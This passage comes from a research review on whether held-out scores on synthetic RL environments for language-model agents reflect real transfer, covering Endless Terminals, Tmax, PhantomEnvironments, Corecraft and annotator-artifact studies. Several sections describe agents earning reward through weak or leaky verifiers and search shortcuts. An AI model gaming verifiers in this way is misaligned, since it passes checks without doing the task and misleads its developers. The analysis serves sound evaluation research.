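Stojanovski and colleagues ran this kind of stricter test using the categories of their library. In the first experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. In the second, they trained on one category and tested on others. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the average gain across all 16 was 9.7 points. After training on algorithmic tasks, the model went from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry.

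For the outside test, they trained two models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry together. On GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1 points and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7. The standard errors are over 1 point on GSM8K and about 0.7 on MATH, so only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than the noise.

Surprisingly, the model gained more across categories than within them, though the two experiments used different test tasks, so their averages aren't strictly comparable. After training on algorithms, its geometry score rose from almost zero to 23%, so it may have learned something that earns reward across the whole library. That could be the answer format. The training reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early rise in reward to it. The scores in the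 tables exclude the bonus, but a verifier may still mark a correct answer wrong if it can't parse the format. Better reasoning could also explain the gain, and the published scores can't separate the two explanations.

### Three distances side by side

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained models on 13 Reasoning Gym families and measured three distances from the training set. The model learns to write a small program from a few examples and then to call that program on new questions. Tam and colleagues tested it on:

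- the 13 trained families, at their hardest setting
- 10 other families from the same library
- outside benchmarks, namely TabMWP-Hard (word problems about tables), GQA (questions about images) and version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL.

The table gives accuracy before and after training, with the gain in brackets.

| Model | Trained families | Unseen families | TabMWP-Hard | GQA | BFCL v4 |
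|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.9 → 86.6 (+24.8) | 47.0 → 78.3 (+31.3) | 19.7 → 40.4 (+20.7) | 20.9 → 42.6 (+21.8) | 45.1 → 48.6 (+3.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.6 → 79.4 (+6.8) | 72.2 → 81.7 (+9.5) | 42.4 → 56.7 (+14.3) | 17.3 → 28.7 (+11.4) | 43.3 → 55.8 (+12.5) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 31.2 → 39.1 (+7.9) | 22.0 → 28.5 (+6.5) | 3.9 → 4.5 (+0.6) | 7.8 → 11.7 (+3.9) | 36.3 → 38.7 (+2.4) |

The gains don't shrink steadily as tasks get further from the training families. Qwen3-8B gained more on each outside benchmark than on the unseen families, which is hard to explain if it mostly learned the quirks of Reasoning Gym. Granite gained less on each outside benchmark. Qwen3-4B's gains on TabMWP-Hard and GQA were about two-thirds of its gain on the unseen families, but its gain on BFCL was only about a tenth.

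The first row looks better than it should for two reasons. First, an untrained Qwen3-4B does much better with a different procedure for writing tools, scoring 77.6 on the trained families, 58.3 on the unseen ones and 35.0 on GQA. Against that baseline, the gain on GQA falls to 7.6 points. Second, Tam and colleagues made TabMWP-Hard themselves by extending the tables of an existing benchmark to as many as 5,000 rows and adding irrelevant columns.

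In the same study, a family holdout revealed a problem that new instances of the trained families would have missed. ReTool, a comparison model that learned by imitating a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 92.2 on the trained families, while Tam and colleagues' own method scored 85.2. A test on new instances of those families alone would therefore have ranked ReTool first. On the unseen families, ReTool scored 63.2 and their method scored 79.9. The two sets are about equally hard for an untrained model that reasons step by step, which scored 58.0 on the trained families and 55.7 on the unseen ones. ReTool's advantage over that model fell from 34 points on trained families to under 8 on unseen ones.

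Accuracy on a holdout from the same library can also be misleading. Part of the training reward comes from a judge, a language model that grades the quality of each tool. When Tam and colleagues replaced their larger judge with Qwen3-8B itself, accuracy on unseen families rose from 81.7 to 85.9, the best result for any model in that experiment, but accuracy on the image benchmark GQA fell from 28.7 to 16.3, slightly below the untrained model. A developer choosing between the judges by accuracy on unseen families would have picked the smaller one, even though training with it left no gain on GQA. The comparison has no error bars, so the 4-point rise may be partly noise, but the 12-point fall is less likely to be noise.

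### LatentGym: leaving out one game at a time

Results from a single random split depend on which families are held out. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) rotate the holdout in *LatentGym* so that every environment is used for testing once.

Mittal and colleagues' agent plays ten rounds of a text game, and the rounds share a hidden regularity. For example, it has to find a number between 1 and 1,000 that is always one of the same two or three values. An agent that notices this can try those values first instead of searching the whole range again. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three games and tested it on a fourth, repeating this for each of the four. They also trained a model on all four games. The table shows the total reward over ten rounds.

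| Game | Untrained | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number Guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word Ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary (accept or reject candidates in turn) | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Training on the other three games raised the reward by 0.56 on average, or 14% by the paper's measure. Training that included the test game raised it by 4.48, so about an eighth of the gain remained when the game was new. Some of the larger gain comes from practice at the test game, which the rotated test is designed to exclude. The gain on Secretary is too small to mean much.

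In a separate experiment, Mittal and colleagues kept the game and changed only the hidden regularity. On the new regularities, the trained agents beat the untrained model by 55% on average, compared with 99% on those they had trained on.

Even the new games were not independent of the training set. All four come from the same suite of text games and use the same sequence of ten rounds, so an agent that learned to look back at earlier rounds would benefit in each. Mittal and colleagues want to teach this skill, but their test can't show whether it works outside this format.

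### PhantomEnvironments: training on rules, testing elsewhere

A team whose own problem families can't provide a separate-origin test can look for one elsewhere. In *PHANTOMENVIRONMENTS*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) train search agents in fictional worlds made entirely by rules and test them on questions about real articles. A program generates fictional people, links them by family and friendship, and writes an article about each one from templates. A grammar produces questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?", with up to seven such steps, and a logic program computes the answers. The agent sees only the question and has to search the articles.

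The researchers first tested the agents in a newly generated world with different people and facts. The agents scored as well there as in their training world at every level of difficulty, and slightly worse in a world ten times larger. These results rule out memorized facts as the explanation for the scores, but the articles and questions in the new worlds still come from the same templates and grammar as those in the training world.

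Kabra and colleagues then tested their four trained models on six search benchmarks that other researchers had built. All four improved on every benchmark. The benchmarks score answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. Average F1 rose from 22.1 to 42.2 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 25.5 to 48.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on bare templates helped a great deal on tests from other origins, though part of the gain probably comes from learning to operate a search tool, which every test requires.

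They also trained agents on the same number of human-written questions about 2018 Wikipedia articles. On three benchmarks built from the same snapshot of Wikipedia, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.7 after this training and 52.2 after training in the fictional worlds. On three benchmarks that rely on later material, the Qwen models scored higher after training in the fictional worlds, and the advantage of real data narrowed for the other models. Human-written training questions can therefore have an origin effect too, since the Wikipedia-trained agents did best on tests that shared their source, much as the game agents in Zelda had.

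In one variant of the fictional worlds, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to some questions, such as a friend whose hobby is reading. They expected the extra complexity to help, but the agents did worse on real benchmarks. The agents had learned to paste the whole question into the search box instead of breaking it into steps, which real questions require. This shortcut worked because an unusual attribute was often enough to bring up the right article. A fresh world from the same generator would also contain unusual attributes, so the shortcut would probably keep earning reward there. Kabra and colleagues found the harm because they also tested on benchmarks that their generator hadn't made.

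## What does a language-model pipeline leave the same in every environment it writes?

The pipeline around a language model is easier to inspect than the model's habits, which nobody can read the way they can read the rules of a hand-written generator. The pipeline works in fixed stages, and each stage leaves something the same in every task it handles, including the held-out ones. Endless Terminals, the pipeline that Gandhi and colleagues built for terminal agents, is a good example because it has only four stages and its builders scored their agents on three tests that vary in how closely they are related to it.

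### Prompts, containers and tests

The pipeline first prompts a language model for a task. Each prompt combines a category (such as log analysis, git operations or database queries), a complexity level (from a single command to a sequence of steps) and a scenario (such as a developer organizing files or a data analyst processing tables), each picked at random from a list. This gives more variety than repeating one prompt, but the held-out tasks come from the same lists. A category that isn't on the list will be missing from both training and test, and the held-out score can't reveal the omission.

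Gandhi and colleagues may have found such a gap when they tested their best agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 6 of the 26 software-engineering tasks at least once, but none of the 11 tasks in mathematics, machine learning and model training. They suggest that their pipeline may cover these subjects too thinly. The evidence is weak because the agent solved only 12 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and an agent with that success rate in every subject would fail all 11 about one time in five.

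For each task, the model writes a request for the agent and a separate note that the agent doesn't see. The note lists exact file contents, paths and the expected final state. The same model therefore decides both what the task is and what counts as completing it.

Next, the model writes tests for the starting state, such as whether the necessary files exist, and a container definition. The pipeline builds the container and runs the tests. If they fail, it returns the error output to the model to fix, for up to three rounds, and discards the task if there is still no valid container. Any setup that the model can't get running in three rounds is therefore missing from both the training set and the held-out set.

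The model then writes the final tests from the hidden note. They check for files with the right contents, changed configurations and computed results. The pipeline runs them on the untouched container to make sure they fail. This catches tests that pass when the agent does nothing, but not tests that pass when it does half the job. Every task also uses the same command format, with one non-interactive command per turn, so no task requires an interactive editor such as vim.

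Tests written by language models tend to miss the same kinds of mistake. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that such tests failed to catch bugs in human-written programs far more often than bugs in model-written ones. The models' errors clustered, while the human errors were diverse. Agents are language models too, so these tests may catch most of their mistakes at the start of training. But reinforcement learning rewards any mistake the tests miss, and tests the same model wrote for a held-out task would probably miss it as well.

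### What the solver filter keeps

The last stage, the solver filter, drops the tasks that o3 fails on all 16 attempts, which are about half of the candidates. Of the remaining tasks, o3 solved roughly half on all 16 attempts, so much of the dataset is easy for a strong model.

The filter makes very hard tasks rare but doesn't cut them off at a fixed level of difficulty. If o3 solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the task survives with probability

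$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

A task that o3 solves one time in ten has an 81% chance of surviving, while one that it solves one time in a hundred has a 15% chance. A good held-out score therefore provides very little evidence about performance on tasks that o3 almost never solves.

The formula also applies to tasks with a hidden flaw, such as the unstated field names in the archiving task described earlier. If o3 guesses the right names one time in ten, such a task has an 81% chance of staying in the dataset. Gandhi and colleagues say that their filter removes underspecified tasks, which is true of those where o3 never guesses correctly, but they don't claim that it catches every flaw of this kind.

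### Scores on three tests

Gandhi and colleagues trained three models on these tasks with proximal policy optimization, an earlier algorithm related to GRPO. The agent received a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after training, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | Pipeline's own development set | OpenThinker development set | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
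|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 → 18.2 (+14.2) | 0.0 → 1.0 (+1.0) | 0.0 → 2.2 (+2.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3 (+42.6) | 3.9 → 8.5 (+4.6) | 2.2 → 3.4 (+1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on terminal work | 42.6 → 59.0 (+16.4) | 9.7 → 10.2 (+0.5) | 1.1 → 6.7 (+5.6) |

Every gain outside the pipeline is much smaller than the gain inside it. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most on the pipeline's own tasks and the least on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 points, and this model went from solving about two to about three. Gandhi and colleagues averaged the trained models' scores over five runs, which reduces the effect of luck in any single run, but with 89 tasks and a success rate of around 5%, the sampling error is still about 2 points. Only the Qwen3-8B gain, from about one task to about six, is clearly larger than that.

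The shared origin may not be the main reason for these differences. Gandhi and colleagues say the gains on the OpenThinker set were small because it includes general software engineering, such as resolving reported issues. Terminal-Bench is also much harder than the pipeline's own tasks. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.8% of it, with more elaborate software around the model and up to 200 turns. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) later found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 92% of a sample of Endless Terminals tasks on the first attempt. A small model could learn a lot about terminals and still fail nearly every Terminal-Bench task, so comparing gains on these tests can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of shared origin.

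Ivison and colleagues also provide the best evidence that models learn more from Endless Terminals than its quirks. They trained a stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 2,492 Endless Terminals tasks with their own training recipe. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark, rose from 20.5% to 28.4%, with standard errors of under 2 points. The tiny gains in the table are therefore partly due to an older training setup and weak starting models, since a model that starts near zero on a hard benchmark can learn without its score rising much.

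### Tmax and its nine axes

Tmax, the pipeline of Ivison and colleagues, draws each task from nine lists instead of three. Gemini 3 Pro writes the tasks.

- The subject comes from nine domains, four to seven types of skill per domain, and three to five specific skills per task.
- The setting comes from a list of user roles, such as an incident responder dealing with a 3 a.m. alert, and a list of programming languages.
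- Two settings control difficulty. One ranges from a short task to one that needs 30 to 60 commands, and the other from plain shell commands to programs and running services.
- The supplied material can be text only or include an image, an audio file, a video, a compiled program, a software package or several connected services.
- The verifier comes in five kinds. It can compare text exactly, require a measurement to pass a threshold, check that a filter blocks bad inputs and admits good ones, compare a program with a reference on random inputs, or send requests to a service.

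The choices of domain, language, difficulty, material and verifier give 30,240 combinations before counting skills and roles. The verifiers are probably the most important addition, because an agent that has learned to satisfy one kind of check can't rely on it across the whole dataset. But there are only five kinds of verifier, and one model fills in the details of every task. Ivison and colleagues also expect their approach to struggle with tasks in large codebases, which are hard to generate, so a held-out Tmax set would have few of them. The domain and skill lists come from an earlier project, Nemotron-Terminal. An agent trained on Tmax and tested on tasks from that project would see tasks written by a different model but based on much the same list of skills.

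Tmax has no solver filter and instead relies on training to skip tasks where every attempt earns the same reward. Its 9-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on roughly 40% of the sampled tasks. Some of these tasks may be broken, but keeping them means the dataset's difficulty isn't limited to what one solver can complete.

Ivison and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examine all 14,601 candidate tasks instead of filtering them. It judged that 76.4% of the tasks had verifiers too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the job and that 10.9% leaked the answer into the starting files. Only 7.7% had no problems. These are a model's judgments, but training on the tasks worked better after GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them. Scores rose from 27.3% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is within that benchmark's noise, and from 59.8% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a companion benchmark.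 If the figures are even roughly right, most of this pipeline's original verifiers shared a weakness, and a held-out set the pipeline made before the repairs would have shared it too.

To compare the variety of datasets, Ivison and colleagues sorted the tasks in each into the same nine domains and calculated

$$\text{Balance} = \frac{e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tasks in domain $i$ and $N$ is the number of domains. A dataset spread evenly over all nine scores 1. Multiplying the balance by nine gives the number of equally common domains that would produce the same score, or the effective number of domains.

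The table compares Tmax and Endless Terminals with four other datasets. TermiGen uses several agents to write terminal tasks from seed prompts. TerminalTraj builds tasks from code repositories, CLI-Gym breaks working repositories to create problems, and SWE-Smith makes bug-fixing tasks. For each dataset, the table gives the effective number of domains, calculated from the published balance scores, and Qwen3.5-9B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training on that dataset. The model scored 20.5% before training.

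| Training set | Effective number of domains, out of 9 | Solved by Gemini 3 Flash on the first attempt | Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax | 9.0 | 49% | 29.6% |
| Endless Terminals | 4.3 | 92% | 28.4% |
| SWE-Smith | 1.3 | 54% | 27.3% |
| CLI-Gym | 2.5 | 41% | 24.6% |
| TermiGen | 5.8 | 57% | 21.2% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3 | 54% | 15.9% |

The balance score doesn't predict how well training transfers. SWE-Smith has almost no domain variety, but training on it raised the evaluation score by nearly 7 points, while training on the more balanced TermiGen raised it by less than 1. Tmax has over five times as many tasks as Endless Terminals and twice the effective number of domains, but it beat Endless Terminals by only 1.2 points, well within the noise.

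The datasets also differ in size, authorship and verifier quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate variety. The measure favors Tmax, because the nine labels are the same nine domains that Tmax samples evenly, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the Tmax tasks and assigned the labels. Still, SWE-Smith's result is some evidence against the idea that sameness of topic ruins transfer. Other kinds of variety may matter more than variety of topic, which is the easiest to count.

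### How recognizable is one model's writing?

Even with more lists, one model still writes the text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) tested whether a model's writing is recognizable. They gave five chat models the same prompts, collected 11,000 answers from each, and trained a classifier to name the model that wrote each one. It was right on 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

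The classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy with the words in random order, and 73.1% with every word replaced by a placeholder so that only the formatting remained. Classifiers for four other models reached at least 88% on prompts from a different dataset. Changing the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, made little difference to the text. Sun and colleagues could tell apart five temperature settings of one model with only 37.9% accuracy. A pipeline that varies its categories and raises the temperature will therefore probably still produce instructions in one recognizable style.

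The evidence conflicts on whether rewriting removes the style. Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase or translate the answers, and a classifier trained on the rewritten text was still right over 91% of the time. Summarizing the answers cut this to 58.1%. But in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), the accuracy of a classifier choosing among seven models fell from 98.7% on the original text to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style.

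The two studies probably tested different things. In the second, another kind of classifier scored only 9.4% after the change of style, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that the classifiers had been trained only on the original text and relied on marks that the rewriting had replaced. Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the rewritten text and found that differences between the source models remained. So when a second model repairs the first one's tasks, a developer probably can't assume the first model's marks are gone just because the wording has changed.

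A model can have a recognizable style without always having the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined ideas by asking models open-ended questions, such as requests for a metaphor about time, and measuring how similar the answers were. The average similarity among 50 answers from one model to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

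Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated questions are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but neither study compared the models with people.

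Answers to the metaphor question did repeat heavily, with 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models comparing time to a river in the reanalysis. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which supports using random categories and scenarios in pipelines like Endless Terminals.

Two models can produce the same idea in slightly different words, so their answers can be similar and still show which model wrote them. If different models tend to generate the same tasks, a test set written by a different model will be less independent of the training set than the change of model suggests.

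Models can also pick up each other's marks. Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models to imitate the same ChatGPT answers, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In reinforcement learning, the agent reads the writing model's instructions but isn't trained to reproduce them. Any marks it picks up would more likely come through the tests, as in the archiving task, and classifiers of chat answers don't measure that.

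### Measurements on environments

Researchers have started to measure how similar environments are, mostly in topic and wording. Li and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to surface patterns if environments are too alike. They report that some pipelines remove tasks whose text is too similar to another task's, and others count the categories or tools that tasks cover. A duplicate check on the text won't detect when two tasks with different stories have tests that rely on the same unstated assumption.

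Task descriptions can also be more repetitive than their average similarity suggests. *AgentMercury* (2026) measures this in a set of synthesized business environments for work such as billing and customer support. Random pairs of task descriptions have an average similarity of only 0.13, but the median similarity between a task and its closest match in the set is 0.83. For 8.3% of tasks, the closest match scores above 0.99, making them near-duplicates.

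Only 17% of the near-twin task pairs come from the same environment, and *AgentMercury* attributes much of the rest to templates that different environments share. Holding out whole environments would therefore leave many pairs divided between the training and held-out sets. The tasks may be less alike than their wording suggests, since they differ mainly in the underlying programs and tools, which an agent must still work with even if it recognizes the template. The tasks separate clearly by domain when sorted by the tools they use.

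*SPADE* (2026) shows how far a model can fall into repetition when it has nothing to start from. In that system, a model designs new environments while reinforcement learning is under way. The measure of variety is the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different items a set amounts to. It starts from the similarities between all pairs of items and calculates

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

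where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of items. Twenty-four identical environments score 1.0. In practice, 24 environments from a mixture of domains score about 21.

When the designer worked without source documents, 24 of its environments had a variety score of about 1.6, equivalent to fewer than two distinct environments. The score rose to about 5.2 around training step 100 and then fell back to about 2. When each environment started from a document in a large collection, the score stayed at the level of the mixed set for all 400 steps. In the run without documents, the agent's best result came near the peak in variety, but one run can't show that variety caused it.

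Source documents make the environments more varied, but they can also link the training and test sets. The main run of *SPADE* made 3,310 environments from 1,513 documents, or more than two per document on average. A developer who held out environments at random would often put environments from the same document in both sets. Holding out whole documents would avoid this, but the same model would still have written every environment.

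These studies measure the topics and writing style of environments. Researchers don't appear to have done the same for verifiers, for example by training a classifier to tell which pipeline wrote a set of tests. Such a study would be more relevant to reinforcement learning, because the verifier determines what the agent is rewarded for.

### A shared property that limited transfer

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAgent, a pipeline that uses the same two Qwen3 models for every task. The larger model invents the task and its tools. The smaller one plays the user, simulates the tools' responses and judges the agent's work. Each of the 15,096 tool-use tasks is based on a different kind of person and has its own tools, about four on average. The pipeline also drops tasks when the larger model's own attempts leave too many steps undone, which is a less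 strict version of a solver filter.

In an early form, the tasks varied in their people and tools, but every request spelled out the steps, so the agent only had to follow them. Lyu and colleagues then had a model rewrite the requests to leave out important details, which the agent could get only by asking the simulated user. They compared training on the two versions using two outside benchmarks, TAU-2, which simulates customer service in three industries, and the multi-turn part of BFCL. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores after different kinds of training. The model in the "reasoning tasks only" row was trained on mathematics and search problems, which were also part of the other two training sets.

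| Training | TAU-2 airline | TAU-2 telecom | TAU-2 retail | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Reasoning tasks only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Plus tool tasks with full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| Plus tool tasks with missing details | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

The tool tasks with full instructions added almost nothing to what the model had gained from the reasoning tasks. When the requests left out details, scores rose by 9 to 22 points on TAU-2 and by 3.5 on BFCL. The version with full instructions had just as many different people and tools, but none of its tasks gave the agent a reason to ask a question. Held-out tasks from that version wouldn't have either, so an agent could have scored well on them without learning to ask. The problem showed up on the outside benchmarks because their tasks depend on information that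 the agent has to request. Some of the gain on TAU-2 may come from its resemblance to the missing-details version, since both use simulated users.

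## Do human authors leave the same kind of mark?

Human authors leave marks on the questions they write, and researchers have measured these marks more directly than those of language models. Many question-answering datasets record who wrote each question, so researchers can hold out one author's questions from training. The best of these studies date from 2019 to 2022 and used models that are small by today's standards, so they are a good guide to how the effect works but not to how large it is now.

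### Three experiments with known authors

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three datasets written by online workers. In MNLI, a worker reads one sentence and writes a second that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither, and the model has to say which. In OpenBookQA, workers write multiple-choice questions based on a given scientific fact. In CommonsenseQA, they write questions that connect two concepts. A few workers wrote most of OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

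The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each dataset and ran three experiments.

1. They attached the author's identity to every question. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the rise on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.
2. They trained the model to name the author from the text alone, choosing among the five most productive authors and "other". The measure was F1, which here combines how often the model is right when it names an author with how many of that author's questions it finds. Scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five authors of CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the top author of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the authors of MNLI.
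3. They tested the model on authors who had written none of its training questions, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They did this for each of the top five authors separately, and for five groups of five authors who had each written little.

The table gives the results of the first and third experiments. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in points, when the test authors were new to the model.

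| Dataset | Examples | Authors | Accuracy without → with author identity | Change, each top author held out | Change, groups of minor authors held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 → 56.4 | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 → 55.3 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 → 84.5 | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

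The 23-point drop on OpenBookQA comes from a group that wrote 0.8% of the dataset, about 44 questions, and it varied by almost 8 points between repeated runs. The overall finding doesn't depend on that group, because accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all five groups. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose for some new authors and fell for others.

### Author or difficulty?

A model may score lower on a new author's questions because it lacks habits it could have learned from that author's other questions, or because the new author writes harder questions. Easy questions from a new author can hide the effect of the missing habits.

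To separate these two explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out author's questions into the training set, replacing the same number of randomly chosen questions, and then tested the model on the author's remaining questions. Seeing a few of the author's questions in training should make little difference if the questions were just hard, but should raise the model's score sharply if it was missing something specific to the author.

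On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five authors. For an author who wrote 6.6% of OpenBookQA, moving a tenth of their questions adds only about 36 to the training set. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, so the differences between its authors are probably differences in difficulty. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and its more even spread of examples across authors made the model less sensitive.

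Before this control, three of CommonsenseQA's top five authors seemed to have no effect, since the model did better on their questions than on a random split. But its scores on their questions still rose when it was given other questions they wrote, so a split by author can show no drop even when an author effect exists.

Geva and colleagues ran the control only on the top authors, so it doesn't show how much of the 23-point drop came from difficulty. It also can't separate an author's wording from their favorite topics, since the moved questions share both with the test questions. This second limit matters less for judging whether a held-out score is too high, because either kind of overlap would raise the score.

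### Guessing answers to video questions

In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in TVQA, a dataset of 152,545 questions about television clips. Each question has five possible answers. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on the questions and answers without the video. It chose the right answer 48.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given only the answers, it scored 46.6%.

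They then took the ten most productive authors and made ten splits, each training on nine authors and testing on the tenth. Accuracy had been 50.6% when all ten authors appeared in both the training and test sets. With one author held out, it fell by 2 to 21 points in nine of the splits and rose by 23 points in the other, an average drop of about 8 points.

These changes mix author effects with difficulty, as the first comparison by Geva and colleagues did. To roughly separate the two, Yang and colleagues also trained separate models, each on a single author's questions, and tested them on new questions by the same author. The table shows the four authors for whom the paper highlights this single-author result. The first column is calculated from the reported changes.

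| Test author | Trained on the other nine authors | Trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| w118 | 73.8% | 90.0% |
| w14 | 48.9% | 64.5% |
| w24 | 30.5% | 31.4% |
| w313 | 30.0% | 24.6% |

The two largest drops in the study, about 20 points each, were for w24 and w313. Their questions were hard to guess even for a model that had trained on the same author, so those drops are weak evidence about author style. Author w14's score dropped by less than 2 points, but training on w14's own questions raised it by about 16 points. Author w118's score rose by 23 points, and training on w118's own questions also raised it by 16 points. These gaps are approximate because the figures come from separate experiments with different training sets.

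These results measure how well a model guesses. A model that also uses the video has less need to guess, and the experiment doesn't show how much its score would fall with new authors.

### Instructions that every author reads

Holding out authors doesn't remove marks that all the authors share. The people who build a dataset usually give writers instructions with a few example questions, and Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found that writers copy the examples. For each of 14 datasets, they found the most common word pattern in the instructions and measured how often it appeared in the questions people wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the written questions. One part of a dataset about time was supposed to test whether a model knows how long events last. All three of its example questions began with "how long",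 and so did 88% of the test questions.

The pattern could be the natural way to ask about the subject. To check, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without seeing the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions from students who had seen examples and in 38% from those who had not. In a second dataset, the examples often asked for somebody's name, and the corresponding figures for that pattern were 32% and 8%. The survey was small, but both differences are large and in the same direction.

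The instructions that every writer works from act much like the fixed lists of categories and scenarios in a language-model pipeline. New writers who follow the same instructions will reproduce the pattern in the test set, so a test with new authors is still a same-origin test if the same organization briefs them.

### Corecraft: expert-written tasks in one simulated company

Some developers hire experts to write agent environments, partly because they distrust synthetic ones. One such environment is Corecraft, from Surge AI, the vendor whose doubts about holdouts appeared earlier. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, describe it as a simulation of customer support at a fictional online shop for computer parts. The agent has 23 tools for tasks such as searching orders and updating tickets, and the shop's data contains over 2,500 records, including customers,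 products and policies. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each one, and a language model judges the agent's final response against those criteria. The training reward is the share of criteria met, but a task counts as passed only if the response meets all of them.

The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, for one epoch on 1,000 tasks. They tested it on 150 held-out Corecraft tasks and three outside benchmarks: BFCL, the retail part of τ²-Bench (a customer-service simulation), and Toolathlon, which covers long tasks across 32 applications.

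| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | +11.39 |
| τ²-Bench retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 |
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | +2.0 |

The model gained the most on the held-out Corecraft tasks, but the gap is hard to interpret because its starting scores differed across the tests. It already passed 91% of BFCL's parallel calls, so it could have gained at most 9 points there. Toolathlon is a closer comparison because the model started from a similarly low score. The relative gain was 36% on Toolathlon and 45% on Corecraft, a modest difference, and Toolathlon includes tasks such as managing servers and grading coursework that have little to do with a parts shop.

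The split between training and held-out tasks was random, so the held-out tasks use the same shop, tools and company policies as the training tasks, and probably come from the same experts. If an expert wrote three of the 1,150 tasks and one is in the test set, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The paper reports no split by author.

One of the shop's quirks shows how hard it can be to tell general skill from familiarity. The order search returns at most ten results and doesn't warn the agent when there are more. GPT-5.2 once received exactly ten orders, assumed the list was complete and answered. Training could teach an agent to be suspicious of any list that stops exactly at its limit, which would help it elsewhere. Or it could teach the agent only that this search tool stops at ten. Either lesson would raise the score on held-out Corecraft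 tasks.

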